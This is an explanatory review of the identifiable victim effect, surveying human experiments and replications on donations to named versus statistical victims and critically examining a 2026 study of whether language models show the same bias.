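# Identified present victims and statistical future victims in the moral judgment of language models

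## What separates an identified victim from a statistical one?

People often do more to help one known person in danger now than a larger number of unknown people who will be harmed later. Donors send money for a sick child whose photograph they have seen, but give little to a vaccination programme that would protect many more children from the same illness. Economists and psychologists have studied this habit for decades, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake. Researchers now give the same choices to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same habit.

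The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a statistical life in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", which is the source of the distinction. He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation to live until Christmas. Strangers will swamp the post office with small change for her. He then imagined a news report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die of preventable causes. This time, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". The girl is an identified victim because she is a particular person known to be in danger. The future patients are statistical victims because some of them will die, but nobody can yet say which.

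Schelling's main aim was to value safety programmes without putting a price on any particular person, as Banzhaf (2013) recounts in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*. The problem had come up earlier at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. In 1950 its analysts recommended attacking the Soviet Union with swarms of cheap, vulnerable propeller bombers, partly because their model gave no weight to the crews' lives. Schelling proposed asking what people would pay to lower their own small risks. In Banzhaf's example, cleaner air in a city of one million lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000. This saves two lives on average, though each resident's own risk barely changes.

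"Statistical life" has been ambiguous ever since. In *The Rights of Statistical People*, Heinzerling (2000) distinguishes between the expected death of someone not yet identified and a sum of small risks, which is not a life. Only the first meaning involves a victim who could be compared with Schelling's girl.

### The child and the well covers

In late 1987 an eighteen-month-old, Jessica McClure, spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, remark that similar resources spent on preventive care could have saved hundreds of children. In a simplified version of the case, $1 million can either free a child trapped in a well today, who will otherwise die, or pay for covers on the region's open wells, which will prevent three deaths on average over the next thirty years,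 but not both.

Someone who feels the pull of the child could be responding to at least seven things.

| What differs | The trapped child | The well covers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Rescuers know which child is in danger | Nobody can say which children would fall |
| Vividness | A face, a voice from the shaft, parents on television | A line in a budget |
| Number | One death prevented | Three deaths prevented on average |
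| Date | Today | Spread over thirty years |
| Certainty | The child will die without the money | There may be six falls or none |
| Concentration of risk | One child bears all of it | Tens of thousands of children bear a little each |
| Existence | The child is alive | Most of the victims are not yet born |

The two choices differ in certainty. If the falls are independent of one another, an average of three leaves about a 5 percent chance that the covers prevent no deaths and about a 20 percent chance that they prevent no more than one. The covers therefore have about an 80 percent chance of saving more lives than the rescue, so a person who chose the child out of caution alone would have to be very cautious. But Jenni and Loewenstein point out that people tend to treat a certain loss as worse than an uncertain loss of the same average size (most would rather take an even chance of losing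 $100 than lose $50 for sure), and they may feel the same way about a certain death.

Concentration, the least obvious entry in the table, is the share of the group at risk that is expected to die. In Jenni and Loewenstein's example, the 120 people likely to die in plane crashes this year are 120 among the millions who fly, but once a plane carrying 120 people has crashed, the victims are 120 out of 120. The same number of deaths seems worse when the group is smaller. In the well example, suppose that 60,000 children will live near the open wells over the thirty years. The covers then lower each child's risk by one in 20,000, while the rescue lowers one child's risk from certainty to zero. But the size of the group depends on how it is defined, since the trapped child is also one of all the children in Texas.

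Statistical victims may also not exist yet. If only children under five fall into wells, every child killed by a fall after the fifth year has not been born yet. Those later years account for two and a half of the three expected deaths.

Each of the seven differences suggests a different explanation, so a preference for the child is little evidence of its own cause. Schelling's example has the same problem and adds another difference, between a voluntary gift and a tax. An experiment has to vary one difference and hold the rest fixed, which is especially hard with identification. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) offers a much cleaner pair than the wells. Five women are in danger. If nobody acts, Alice will die, and so will one of the other four. One action saves Alice, the other saves whichever of the four would have died, and there is time for only one. The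 two options are equal in number and date, all five women exist, and either action is sure to save somebody. But Alice faces certain death and each of the others a one-in-four chance, so the concentration of risk still differs. This difference is hard to remove, because knowing who the victim will be means knowing that the whole risk falls on that person.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found a way to test identification alone. They gave people a letter from a housing charity describing four families in need. Some people read that the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and others that it would choose later. Neither version revealed the family. To the reader, each family had the same chance of getting the house in both versions, and the identical descriptions made neither version more vivid. The versions differed only in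 whether a particular family had already been chosen, which is about the weakest form of identification possible.

### Three patterns, and what each one concerns

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to an identified victim than to statistical victims in equal need. Strictly, it concerns only the first row of the table, but experiments often vary the second row too. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) describes an identified victim as one who appears in the appeal with, for instance, a photo, a name or a story. If such an appeal increases help, the story could be the cause. A related finding, the singularity effect, is that identification increases help for a single victim but has less effect, or none, for a group.

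Scope insensitivity means valuing an outcome almost the same when the number of people affected changes greatly. Somebody who would pay as much to prevent one death as to prevent three has already rejected the main argument for the covers, whether or not any victim is identified. Valuations usually rise with the number affected, but less than proportionally. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) reports a task in which 25 people in Britain allocated imaginary public money. On average, they allocated £13,175 to save one life at home and about £23,000 to save thirty-two.

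Temporal discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes, for whatever reason. Frederick, Loewenstein and O’Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, insist on the width of the term, which takes in reasons such as uncertainty about whether the later outcome will happen at all. Pure time preference is narrower: it gives a harm less weight only because it is later, and not because it is less certain or less severe. So temporal discounting can involve both the date and the certainty rows, and pure time preference only the date. In the standard model a harm *t* years away gets the weight

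1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 3 percent a year, three deaths spread evenly over thirty years weigh about as much as two deaths today, and the covers still win. The rate has to reach nearly 10 percent before the covers and the rescue come out level. Discounting could explain a preference for the child by itself, then, but only at a steep rate. A milder rate could do it in company with a weak response to numbers.

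Two rows fit none of the three patterns. A person might choose the child because it seems unfair to let one individual carry the entire risk, or because people who do not exist yet have a weaker claim. Philosophers have defended both positions, and a test that leaves them out will misclassify them as one of the three patterns.

It also matters whether people see the options together or separately. The well example is a joint evaluation because it presents both choices. News audiences in 1987 were making a separate evaluation, since they saw Jessica McClure but no budget for well covers. According to Moche and colleagues, the identifiable victim effect and the singularity effect mostly occur in separate evaluation, and donors who see the options together tend to favour the larger number.

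The patterns are easy to confuse because future victims are nearly always statistical. Which child falls into a well in year twelve depends on where families move, who is born and who is playing outside that day. But a doctor may know that a particular patient carries a gene that will cause a fatal illness in twenty years, which makes that patient an identified victim of a future harm.

Present victims are not always identified. In *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) count people who "already suffer" among unidentified victims. Suppose a contaminated batch of medicine has gone out to ten thousand patients and will kill three of those who have taken it. The three are already ill, but they are statistical victims until somebody tests them. Researchers need cases like this one to separate identification from delay.

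The two options in the example also differ in whether anyone can be identified later. If the money goes to the rescue, some child will fall into an uncovered well in a later year, and people will then know the child's name and gather at the well. If the money goes to the covers, nobody will ever know which children they saved. Żuradzki goes further and argues that for measures such as mass vaccination there may be no fact of the matter about who would otherwise have died.

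### Where language models come in

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, lists medical triage, grant evaluation and advice on charitable giving among the tasks in which language models face choices of this kind, but gives no figures on how often they are used this way. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals written by models outperformed appeals by human writers. The stakes were only a ten-cent bonus, and 496 of the 642 participants in the second study gave away at least part of it. For triage, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) simulated choices between patients and found that added context, such as survey results, significantly shifted the models' preferences in 68 percent of conditions. Policy advice can involve such choices on a larger scale. Żuradzki describes a dispute over how to divide AIDS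 budgets in Africa between treating people who are already ill and preventing new infections. An official who asks a chatbot for help with such a budget is presenting it with the same kind of choice as in the example of the child and the well covers.

The chatbot's answer depends on how its developers trained it. They first train a base model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the opening of a charity letter, a base model will continue the letter. Asked where the $1 million should go, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions of the same sort. Any leaning towards the trapped child at this stage comes from the text, which includes a great many fundraising appeals and a fair amount of criticism of them by economists.

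Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example requests with good answers, and usually on human ratings as well. People compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the wells case, this could push a model towards the child if raters like warmth, or towards the covers if they like careful cost comparisons. Reasoning models go through a further stage, in which developers reward correct final answers, largely in mathematics and programming, and the model learns to write out a chain of thought before it answers.

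Raiyan compared two sizes of Llama 3, a model family from Meta, before and after instruction tuning to see what the tuning changed. Raiyan acknowledges that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because the two versions of each model may differ in other ways, including their training data.

To compare results across studies, researchers mostly report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. If donors give an average of $2.60 to an identified victim and $2.20 to statistical victims, with a standard deviation of $2, then *d* is 0.2, which is usually called small. A randomly chosen donor from the first group would then give more than one from the second about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. When *d* is 0.8, usually called large, the figure is about 71.

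Because *d* divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the answers, it can mislead when comparing models with people. Human donors differ a lot from one another, but a single model asked the same question a hundred times may give nearly the same answer each time, so even a trivial gap produces a large *d*. For example, averages of $3.10 and $3.00 with a standard deviation of ten cents give a *d* of 1, while the forty-cent gap among the human donors gave a *d* of 0.2.

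## How strongly do people favour identified victims?

For almost thirty years after Schelling's essay, the evidence that people favour identified victims consisted mainly of stories like Jessica McClure's. In 1997, Jenni and Loewenstein ran what they believed was the first systematic test of the idea. They considered four possible explanations: vividness, certainty, the concentration of risk, and timing, since people usually decide about a rescue after the accident instead of before it. They wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in one of these ways and asked 127 people, mostly students, how important it was to act.

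Only the concentration of risk consistently affected people's judgments. One road-safety programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a particular interchange, and another would save 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on American roads. Of the 86 people who rated the programmes separately, 44 rated the interchange higher and 13 rated it lower. Among people who compared the two side by side, 21 favoured the interchange programme and 3 favoured the other. More people judged certain deaths worse than probable deaths than the reverse in separate ratings (26 to 6), but the difference was small in direct comparison (11 to 8). Describing the victim as a young secretary driving to see her parents made no significant difference. On timing, more people ranked prevention above rescue than the reverse.

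A second study, with 121 adults at Pittsburgh's airport, combined all four differences. Participants imagined running a hospital and refusing a request that had a 0.1 percent chance of saving a life. Some refused an experimental treatment for a child with lead poisoning, and others refused lead tests for every child in the area. In both versions, a child then died. Those who refused the treatment expected to feel more responsible, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Vividness again had no effect in a separate test, where adding a photograph to a news story about an earthquake victim did not make people care more. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be due entirely to concentration. But they measured opinions, not donations, and they acknowledge that a programme that saves 25 out of 25 people may simply sound more effective.

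Small and Loewenstein doubted that concentration fully explained the effect. Besides the housing-charity letter, they ran a game in which students started with $10 each and half of them lost it by drawing a card. Each student who still had money could share it with one of the losers, known only by a number. The 39 students who drew their partner's number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and the 37 who decided first and drew afterwards gave $2.12. In the housing experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. They gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when it would choose later. Vividness cannot explain either result. The housing result is fragile, though, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

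### Sympathy and calculation

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) used a much stronger form of identification in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other described food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. People gave an average of $2.83 after receiving the letter about Rokia and $1.17 after receiving the one with statistics.

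The researchers mainly wanted to know how learning about this habit affects donations, so half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. After the lesson, people gave similar amounts in both cases because donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics stayed at about the same level, $1.26.

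Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were supposed to give Rokia less. To check, the researchers gave another 99 people a lesson that described the same habit either as reacting more to individuals or as reacting less to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and all four average donations were between $1.00 and $1.43.

Two further experiments left out the lesson. In the first, with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 for Rokia's letter alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone and $1.43 for a letter with both. In the second, 165 people first answered either simple arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby". Donations to Rokia averaged $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings. Donations for the statistical appeal averaged about $1.50 in both groups.

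Small and colleagues explain the pattern by two ways of thinking. A single child arouses quick sympathy, which deliberate thought can weaken. Statistics arouse little sympathy, and deliberate thought neither weakens nor increases it. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," they write. They also suggest that charities may be right to show one child on a poster even when the money goes to a general fund, because an appeal without an identified child might raise less money overall.

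The evidence does not fully support this explanation. Every group in the last experiment answered warm-up questions, so the arithmetic may have lowered donations, or the questions about feelings may have raised them. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. The two letters also differed in several ways, including the number of victims, the country and how much difference $5 could make.

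### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, separately varied the number of victims and how much people knew about them. They asked 247 students in Jerusalem how much they would give to help either one sick child or eight, who would die unless the public raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The total was the same in both cases. Students offered an average of 47 shekels for an unidentified child and 84 for a child whose age, name and photograph they had seen. When they knew only the child's age and name, they offered an average of 73, which did not differ reliably from 47. For the eight children, the averages stayed between 43 and 47 shekels however much the students knew about them.

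This is the singularity effect, and it also appeared with real money. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), 153 students who had just earned 20 shekels could donate any part of it to the same cause. The table shows their average donations in shekels.

| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Identified by age, name and photograph | 10.7 | 5.0 |
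| Unidentified | 6.6 | 8.2 |

Identification raised donations to the single child and, to the researchers' surprise, lowered donations to the group. The single child may have seemed to need strangers' help more because, if the total is fixed, each of eight families has to raise only an eighth of it. Kogut and Ritov tested this explanation with 67 other students by setting the same price per child. The students still offered more hypothetical money for one identified child (39 shekels) than for eight (28).

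The preference disappeared when students could compare the two appeals. In a second experiment with real money, where different students judged each appeal, they gave an average of 9.5 shekels to a single child and 5.6 to a group of seven. Students who saw both appeals on one page, and could give to either or both, divided their money almost evenly. When students could give to only one, 43 of 62 chose the group and 19 chose the single child, though about a third of the 62 gave nothing. But comparison made students less generous, much as the statistics had done with Rokia's letter. They gave 5.5 shekels in total when they could split the money and 7.6 when they had to choose, both less than the 9.5 that the single child received alone.

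Kogut and Ritov propose that distress explains the singularity effect. In a study of 112 students, those who had read about one identified child rated themselves 5.3 out of 7 for feeling "worried, upset and sad", against 4.0 to 4.4 in the other three conditions. Ratings of sympathy and compassion hardly differed. Students who reported more distress also offered more money, and adjusting statistically for distress weakened the singularity effect but did not quite remove it. The students rated their feelings after deciding what to give, so some may have chosen ratings to fit the amount. In a follow-up with real money, 78 students rated their feelings first. Distress was again higher for one child than for eight, and donations were about twice as large (6.4 shekels against 3.2).

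Sympathy and distress give people different reasons to donate. Someone who feels sympathy wants the child to recover, while someone who feels distress may partly want to stop feeling bad, and could do that by looking away instead. The evidence does not settle which feeling matters, though sympathy ratings followed the pattern of donations in a third experiment in *The singularity effect*. That experiment asked for donations towards places for gifted toddlers on an expensive study programme. Identification raised offers for a single child only if the child came from a poor family and so needed the help.

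The preference for identified victims may also vary by culture. In *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, Kogut, Slovic and Vastfjall (2015) found the singularity effect among western Israelis but not among Bedouin participants, and they describe Bedouin culture as more collectivist. Most of the other experiments used students in Israel or the United States, so their results may not apply to people in general.

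### Distance

Identification may matter more for some victims than for others. In *How far is the suffering?*, Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018) varied how close the donor felt to the victim. They told 214 Israeli students about a seriously ill student who needed expensive medicine and came from their department, their university or only their country. Some participants also saw the patient's initials. All participants had just received 10 shekels and could give any amount.

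Average donations to the patient without initials fell from 8.2 shekels when the patient was in the same department as the donor to 7.5 in the same university and 5.8 in the same country. Donations to the patient with initials averaged 7.9, 7.9 and 8.6. Identification made no difference when the patient was close to the donor, but raised donations by nearly half when the patient was furthest away. An earlier study in the same paper, with 215 students and hypothetical money, produced a similar pattern for a sick child from the student's neighbourhood, town or country. After the 2016 earthquake in central Italy, 135 current and former students in Padua were also less willing to help unidentified survivors the further away they felt from the area, but no less willing to help a young man called Giovanni. Their physical distance from the area did not predict their answers.

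The statistical support is modest. In the one study with real donations, the difference between the two patterns was statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

Kogut and colleagues did not test distance in time and left it to future research. If time works like social distance, a delay should reduce help for statistical victims more than for identified ones. People would then care almost as much about the patient whose gene will cause a fatal illness in twenty years as about someone who is ill now, but much less about the unknown children who will fall into wells in twenty years. Some of what looks like discounting of the future would be a response to victims being unidentified. But time may work differently, since at least one experiment with a long delay found the reverse of the usual effect, with less help for the identified victim. Few future victims can be identified, so identification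 could rarely protect them from any effect of distance.

### How large is the effect?

The early experiments suggest a medium or large effect. The table gives Cohen's *d*, calculated from the published averages and spreads, for six comparisons between an identified victim and one or more unidentified victims. The last row is a recent replication. The figure for the Rokia study covers only people who had not read the lesson.

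| Experiment | People in the experiment | Money | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing game | 76 | Real | 0.6 |
| Sick child, distress study | 112 | Hypothetical | 0.3 |
| Rokia and the statistics | 121 | Real | 0.9 |
| Sick child, 20 shekels | 153 | Real | 0.6 |
| Housing charity | 234 | Real | 0.3 |
| Replication of the distress study | 2,003 | Hypothetical | 0.0 |

One reason to distrust the large values is that they come from small samples. With thirty people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is above about 0.5. If the true effect is 0.1, any significant result from a study that small is at least five times too large, and journals have tended to publish significant results. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600 people in each group, far more than any of the early studies had.

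A 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 comparisons from 13 articles and found an average correlation of *r* = 0.05. This corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.10, half of what is usually called small. At that size, a randomly chosen donor who saw the identified victim would give more than one who did not about 53 times in 100. In the housing experiment, an effect this size would have meant an extra 23 cents out of $5.

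The effect varied around this average. With a single identified victim, *r* was 0.10 (a *d* of about 0.2), while for identified groups it was slightly negative, in line with the singularity effect. The effect was also clearer in studies that used photographs, children in poverty and real donations, although these differences could easily be due to chance. The average *r* was 0.13 when the comparison was with one unidentified person, but only 0.01 when it was with a group, which is the contrast most like the child and the well covers.

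The meta-analysis is an imperfect guide because it left out the sharing game and the housing letter, which isolate identification best. It also included people who had read the lesson about Rokia, and including them lowers the average because the lesson was meant to remove the effect.

In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the Rokia study with hypothetical donations, having preregistered their predictions and analysis before collecting the data. They found no effect. Identification accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in donations in the original study. For the replication, FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas, gives an estimate of zero and an upper limit of 0.3 percent. That limit corresponds to a *d* of about 0.11, so the replication rules out an effect as large as the original but not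 one as small as the average in the meta-analysis.

In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated the distress study online with 2,003 Americans, also with a preregistered plan. People offered no more for a single identified child than for a single unidentified one, and the effect of identification did not differ between one child and eight. They did favour victims from their own group, so they were not simply ignoring what they read.

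One fair objection to the replication of the Rokia research is that its donations were imaginary, while the original participants held five one-dollar bills. People giving imaginary money may answer carelessly or generously whatever the appeal. The objection does not apply to the distress study, because the original donations there were hypothetical too. There is also some evidence from real donors. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, who report that the effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

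Another possibility is that the effect has faded. Charities have featured single children in their appeals for decades, and many people who take online surveys have probably read about the psychology behind them. If a short lesson removed the effect from Rokia's letter, wide public knowledge might do the same. Nobody has shown this, and a simpler explanation is that the early studies overestimated the effect.

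Other research also supports the singularity effect. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis with 13,259 participants in 95 samples, found that people tend to help less as the group of victims grows. But help could fall as the number of victims rises even if identifying them made no difference.

On this evidence, identification probably raises donations by a *d* of about 0.1 on average, and possibly by nothing. An effect of around 0.2 is plausible in the most favourable conditions, where the appeal shows a photograph of one child in serious need through no fault of their own, and the donor has real money to give and sees no other appeal. If the distance studies are right, the effect is also larger when the victim is a stranger from far away. An effect of 0.5 or more, as one would have expected from the early experiments, now looks very unlikely for an ordinary appeal and would be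 a poor benchmark for judging whether a language model is more biased than people.

The public response to Jessica McClure was real, and Kogut and colleagues mention a similar case. A photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a Syrian child who drowned in September 2015, led to a peak in donations to a Red Cross campaign for refugees. But people remember these cases because the response was exceptional. Newspapers and charities publish photographs of children in danger every week, and most bring in far less money. The famous cases also combined a face with a sudden emergency, constant news coverage and the knowledge that everybody else was watching, and a letter about Rokia could not reproduce those conditions.

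## Do language models favour identified victims?

Raiyan's study from April 2026 was the first large one to test whether language models favour identified victims. Its ten experiments collected 51,955 usable answers from 16 models by nine developers. On average, the models gave slightly more to a named child than to famine victims described by statistics. But several models gave more to the famine victims, and the experiments cannot show that identification caused the difference.

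Experiment 1 copies the Rokia study almost word for word. The prompt tells the model that it has earned $5 for a survey and may give any of it to Save the Children, then describes either one hungry child or food shortages affecting more than 20 million people in four African countries. The model answers in whole dollars. Each description has five versions, and those about a child vary the name, age and country. Some prompts tell the model to answer as a study participant, some tell it to act as a donation adviser, and some give it no role. The prompts also differ in whether they ask how much the model would give, how much a typical person should give, or how much it would advise somebody to give.

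Raiyan ran each prompt three times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Across 3,726 answers, the named children received an average of $4.06 and the statistical victims $3.79 (Cohen's *d* = 0.223). The table gives each model's average donations, with *d* overall and at each temperature.

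| Model | Named child | Statistics | *d* | *d* at 0 | *d* at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | no spread |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
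| Llama 3 70B base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | – | 0.41 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
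| Llama 3 8B base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −0.70 | 0.34 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

### Why the average describes few of the models

Only IBM's Granite 3.3 8B has a *d* within 0.1 of the average, and it gave $5 almost regardless of what it read. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave $5, the maximum, every time, so each has a *d* of zero. Raiyan reports that the average rises to 0.265 without those two models. Their zeros are not evidence that they value the victims equally, because a model that already gives famine victims the maximum cannot give a child more.

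At the other end, Raiyan suggests that GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave less to the child because their training favours utilitarian reasoning, which aims at the greatest total benefit. There is less evidence for this than the number of trials suggests, because the repeats added almost nothing. At a temperature of 0.7, thirteen of the models gave fifty answers to each description, ten for each of its five versions. The average of fifty whole-dollar answers can be any multiple of two cents, but all 26 of these averages are multiples of 20 cents, as they would be with only five answers. Each model almost certainly gave the same answer all ten times it saw a version, so each average rests on five separate answers.

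There are so few answers that some models' individual donations can be inferred from the published figures. Claude Opus 4.6 gave $3 in every case except one, when it gave $2 to one of the five children at temperature 0. Its preference for statistical victims comes entirely from that $1 difference. Granite's apparent preference for the child comes from one version of the statistics, which received $3 at temperature 0 while everything else received $5.

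The effect changed sign between temperatures in two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2. Raiyan suggests that these models contain conflicting tendencies, which different temperatures bring out. That is possible, but the changes could also be due to chance. With five answers on each side, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is about 1.5 or more, and most of the figures in the last two columns are smaller than that. Kimi K2.5, at the top of the table, has only 35 trials in total, and at temperature 0.7 it seems to have received one version of each description. For the smaller Llama base model, the overall figure and the breakdown by temperature have opposite signs.

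The agreement between temperatures is the more dependable part of the result. Six models (Llama 3 70B Instruct, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) gave more to the named child at both temperatures, while Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B did so at neither. Models quite likely differ in this respect, but the sizes and exact order in the table are not very reliable.

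The average is also uncertain. When Raiyan splits all 3,726 trials by temperature, *d* is 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at temperature 0.7. About three quarters of the trials used 0.7, so weighting by trials gives an average of roughly 0.13. The headline figure is higher, perhaps because Raiyan gives each model equal weight.

The results for individual models also cover only 1,823 trials, about half of the experiment. Rokia received about 36 cents more than the statistical victims in those trials but only about 17 cents more over the whole experiment, so there was almost no gap in the other half. Perhaps one of the roles or questions removed the effect. If models favour Rokia when they answer for themselves but not when they advise a donor, that difference would matter a great deal in practice.

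Raiyan describes the effect in models as about twice the human one, taking a *d* of 0.10 as the human figure for a single victim. But 0.10 is the average over all the comparisons in the 2016 meta-analysis. For single identified victims, that analysis found about 0.2, about the same as in the models. For an identified victim against a group, which is the comparison in experiment 1, it found about 0.02. The original study by Small and colleagues found about 0.9 with these same two letters, and the replication by Maier and colleagues found no effect. So the models could be more or less biased than people, depending on which human result is used. A model's *d* is also hard to compare with a human one because the model's answers vary so little.

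### Identification or something else?

The two descriptions in experiment 1 have the same problem as the original letters, because they differ in the number of victims as well as in whether the victims are identified. The letter about Rokia also explains that the money will help feed her and provide education and basic medical care, while the statistics only describe the crisis. A model could prefer Rokia because her letter makes clear what $5 would achieve.

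Identifying a victim usually means giving more information about that victim, and Small and Loewenstein designed their housing letter to avoid this problem. Their test would be easy to run on a language model because it needs only two versions of a letter. None of Raiyan's ten experiments isolates identification in this way.

Experiment 8 comes closer because it holds the number of victims fixed. It describes either one child or eight children in a medical centre in sub-Saharan Africa, who may die of malnutrition and a treatable illness. Each case has four versions, ranging from no personal details to a full story. The full story raised the average donation from $3.33 to $3.59 for one child (*d* = 0.25) and from $3.13 to $3.59 for eight children (*d* = 0.38).

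Kogut and Ritov found the opposite pattern in students, though Majumder and colleagues could not reproduce it. The effect may be larger in groups simply because the full version for eight children contains eight short biographies, and so adds far more text than the full version for one.

Experiment 8 varies how much the model reads about a patient but, strictly speaking, not whether the patient is identified. Even the child without a name is a particular patient in a particular hospital, and the doctors know who is in danger. The experiment therefore tests the effect of vividness and information, which is useful because fundraisers can change both.

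In experiment 8, Raiyan also asked the models to rate their distress and sympathy. The distress ratings statistically accounted for about 27 percent of the effect on donations, compared with 6 percent for sympathy, which resembles Kogut and Ritov's finding about distress. But the answer form put the donation before the ratings. Language models write from left to right, so the amount could easily have influenced the ratings, but not the other way round.

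Donations did not rise steadily as the models were given more detail about a victim, which suggests that the amount of detail alone does not explain how much they gave. Experiment 9 collected 6,148 answers about a single victim, adding one kind of detail at a time. Adding an age ("a 7-year-old") to the barest description produced the largest rise, 38 cents. Adding the child's sex, name and home town then lowered the average to $3.27, and only the full story raised it again, to $3.62.

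Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes the child seem like a data point. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. Raiyan acknowledges that age and sex may also make a victim seem more vulnerable, which could explain the first rise without identification. The name is better evidence about identification, because people ordinarily identify somebody by name, and donations fell over the steps that included it.

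Experiment 10 produced by far the largest effects. It compared children in Appalachia, Moldova and Mali, described either as one named child or by regional statistics. The effect of identification was *d* = 1.26 for the American child, 1.14 for the Moldovan and 0.99 for the Malian. The named American child received $4.08 and the named Malian child $3.80, while the statistical victims in all three places received between $2.80 and $2.88.

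Differences between the descriptions could explain why the effect is five times as large as in experiment 1. Each named child is in hospital, is badly underweight and will be in danger of dying without money for treatment. The statistical descriptions mention poverty, poor access to health care and children with "serious, treatable illnesses", but not that anyone will die. The donation in the prompt is also for "the medical treatment described below", but the statistical descriptions include no treatment. A donor with no preference for identified individuals could therefore reasonably give more to the named child.

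The effect of distance is easier to interpret because the comparison is between two named children. Raiyan finds a modest preference of 28 cents for the nearer child and attributes it largely to GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 for near victims and $2.76 for far ones. Heavily tuned models such as the Llama 3 assistants gave $5 to every child. The descriptions were not perfectly matched for need, since the Malian girl weighs 28 pounds and the American girl 35 at the same age, but that should have favoured the Malian girl. Kogut and colleagues found the reverse pattern in Israeli students, for whom identification mattered most when the patient was furthest away. Raiyan treats the United States as near because so much training text is Western and in English, but it is unclear what "near" means for a model.

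### Comparing the two appeals

In experiment 4, some prompts described only the child, some only the statistics, and others both. The child received $2.94 and the statistical victims $2.78 when described separately (*d* = 0.14). Raiyan reports an average of $2.85 for the prompts with both, and concludes that comparison weakens the effect, as it does in people.

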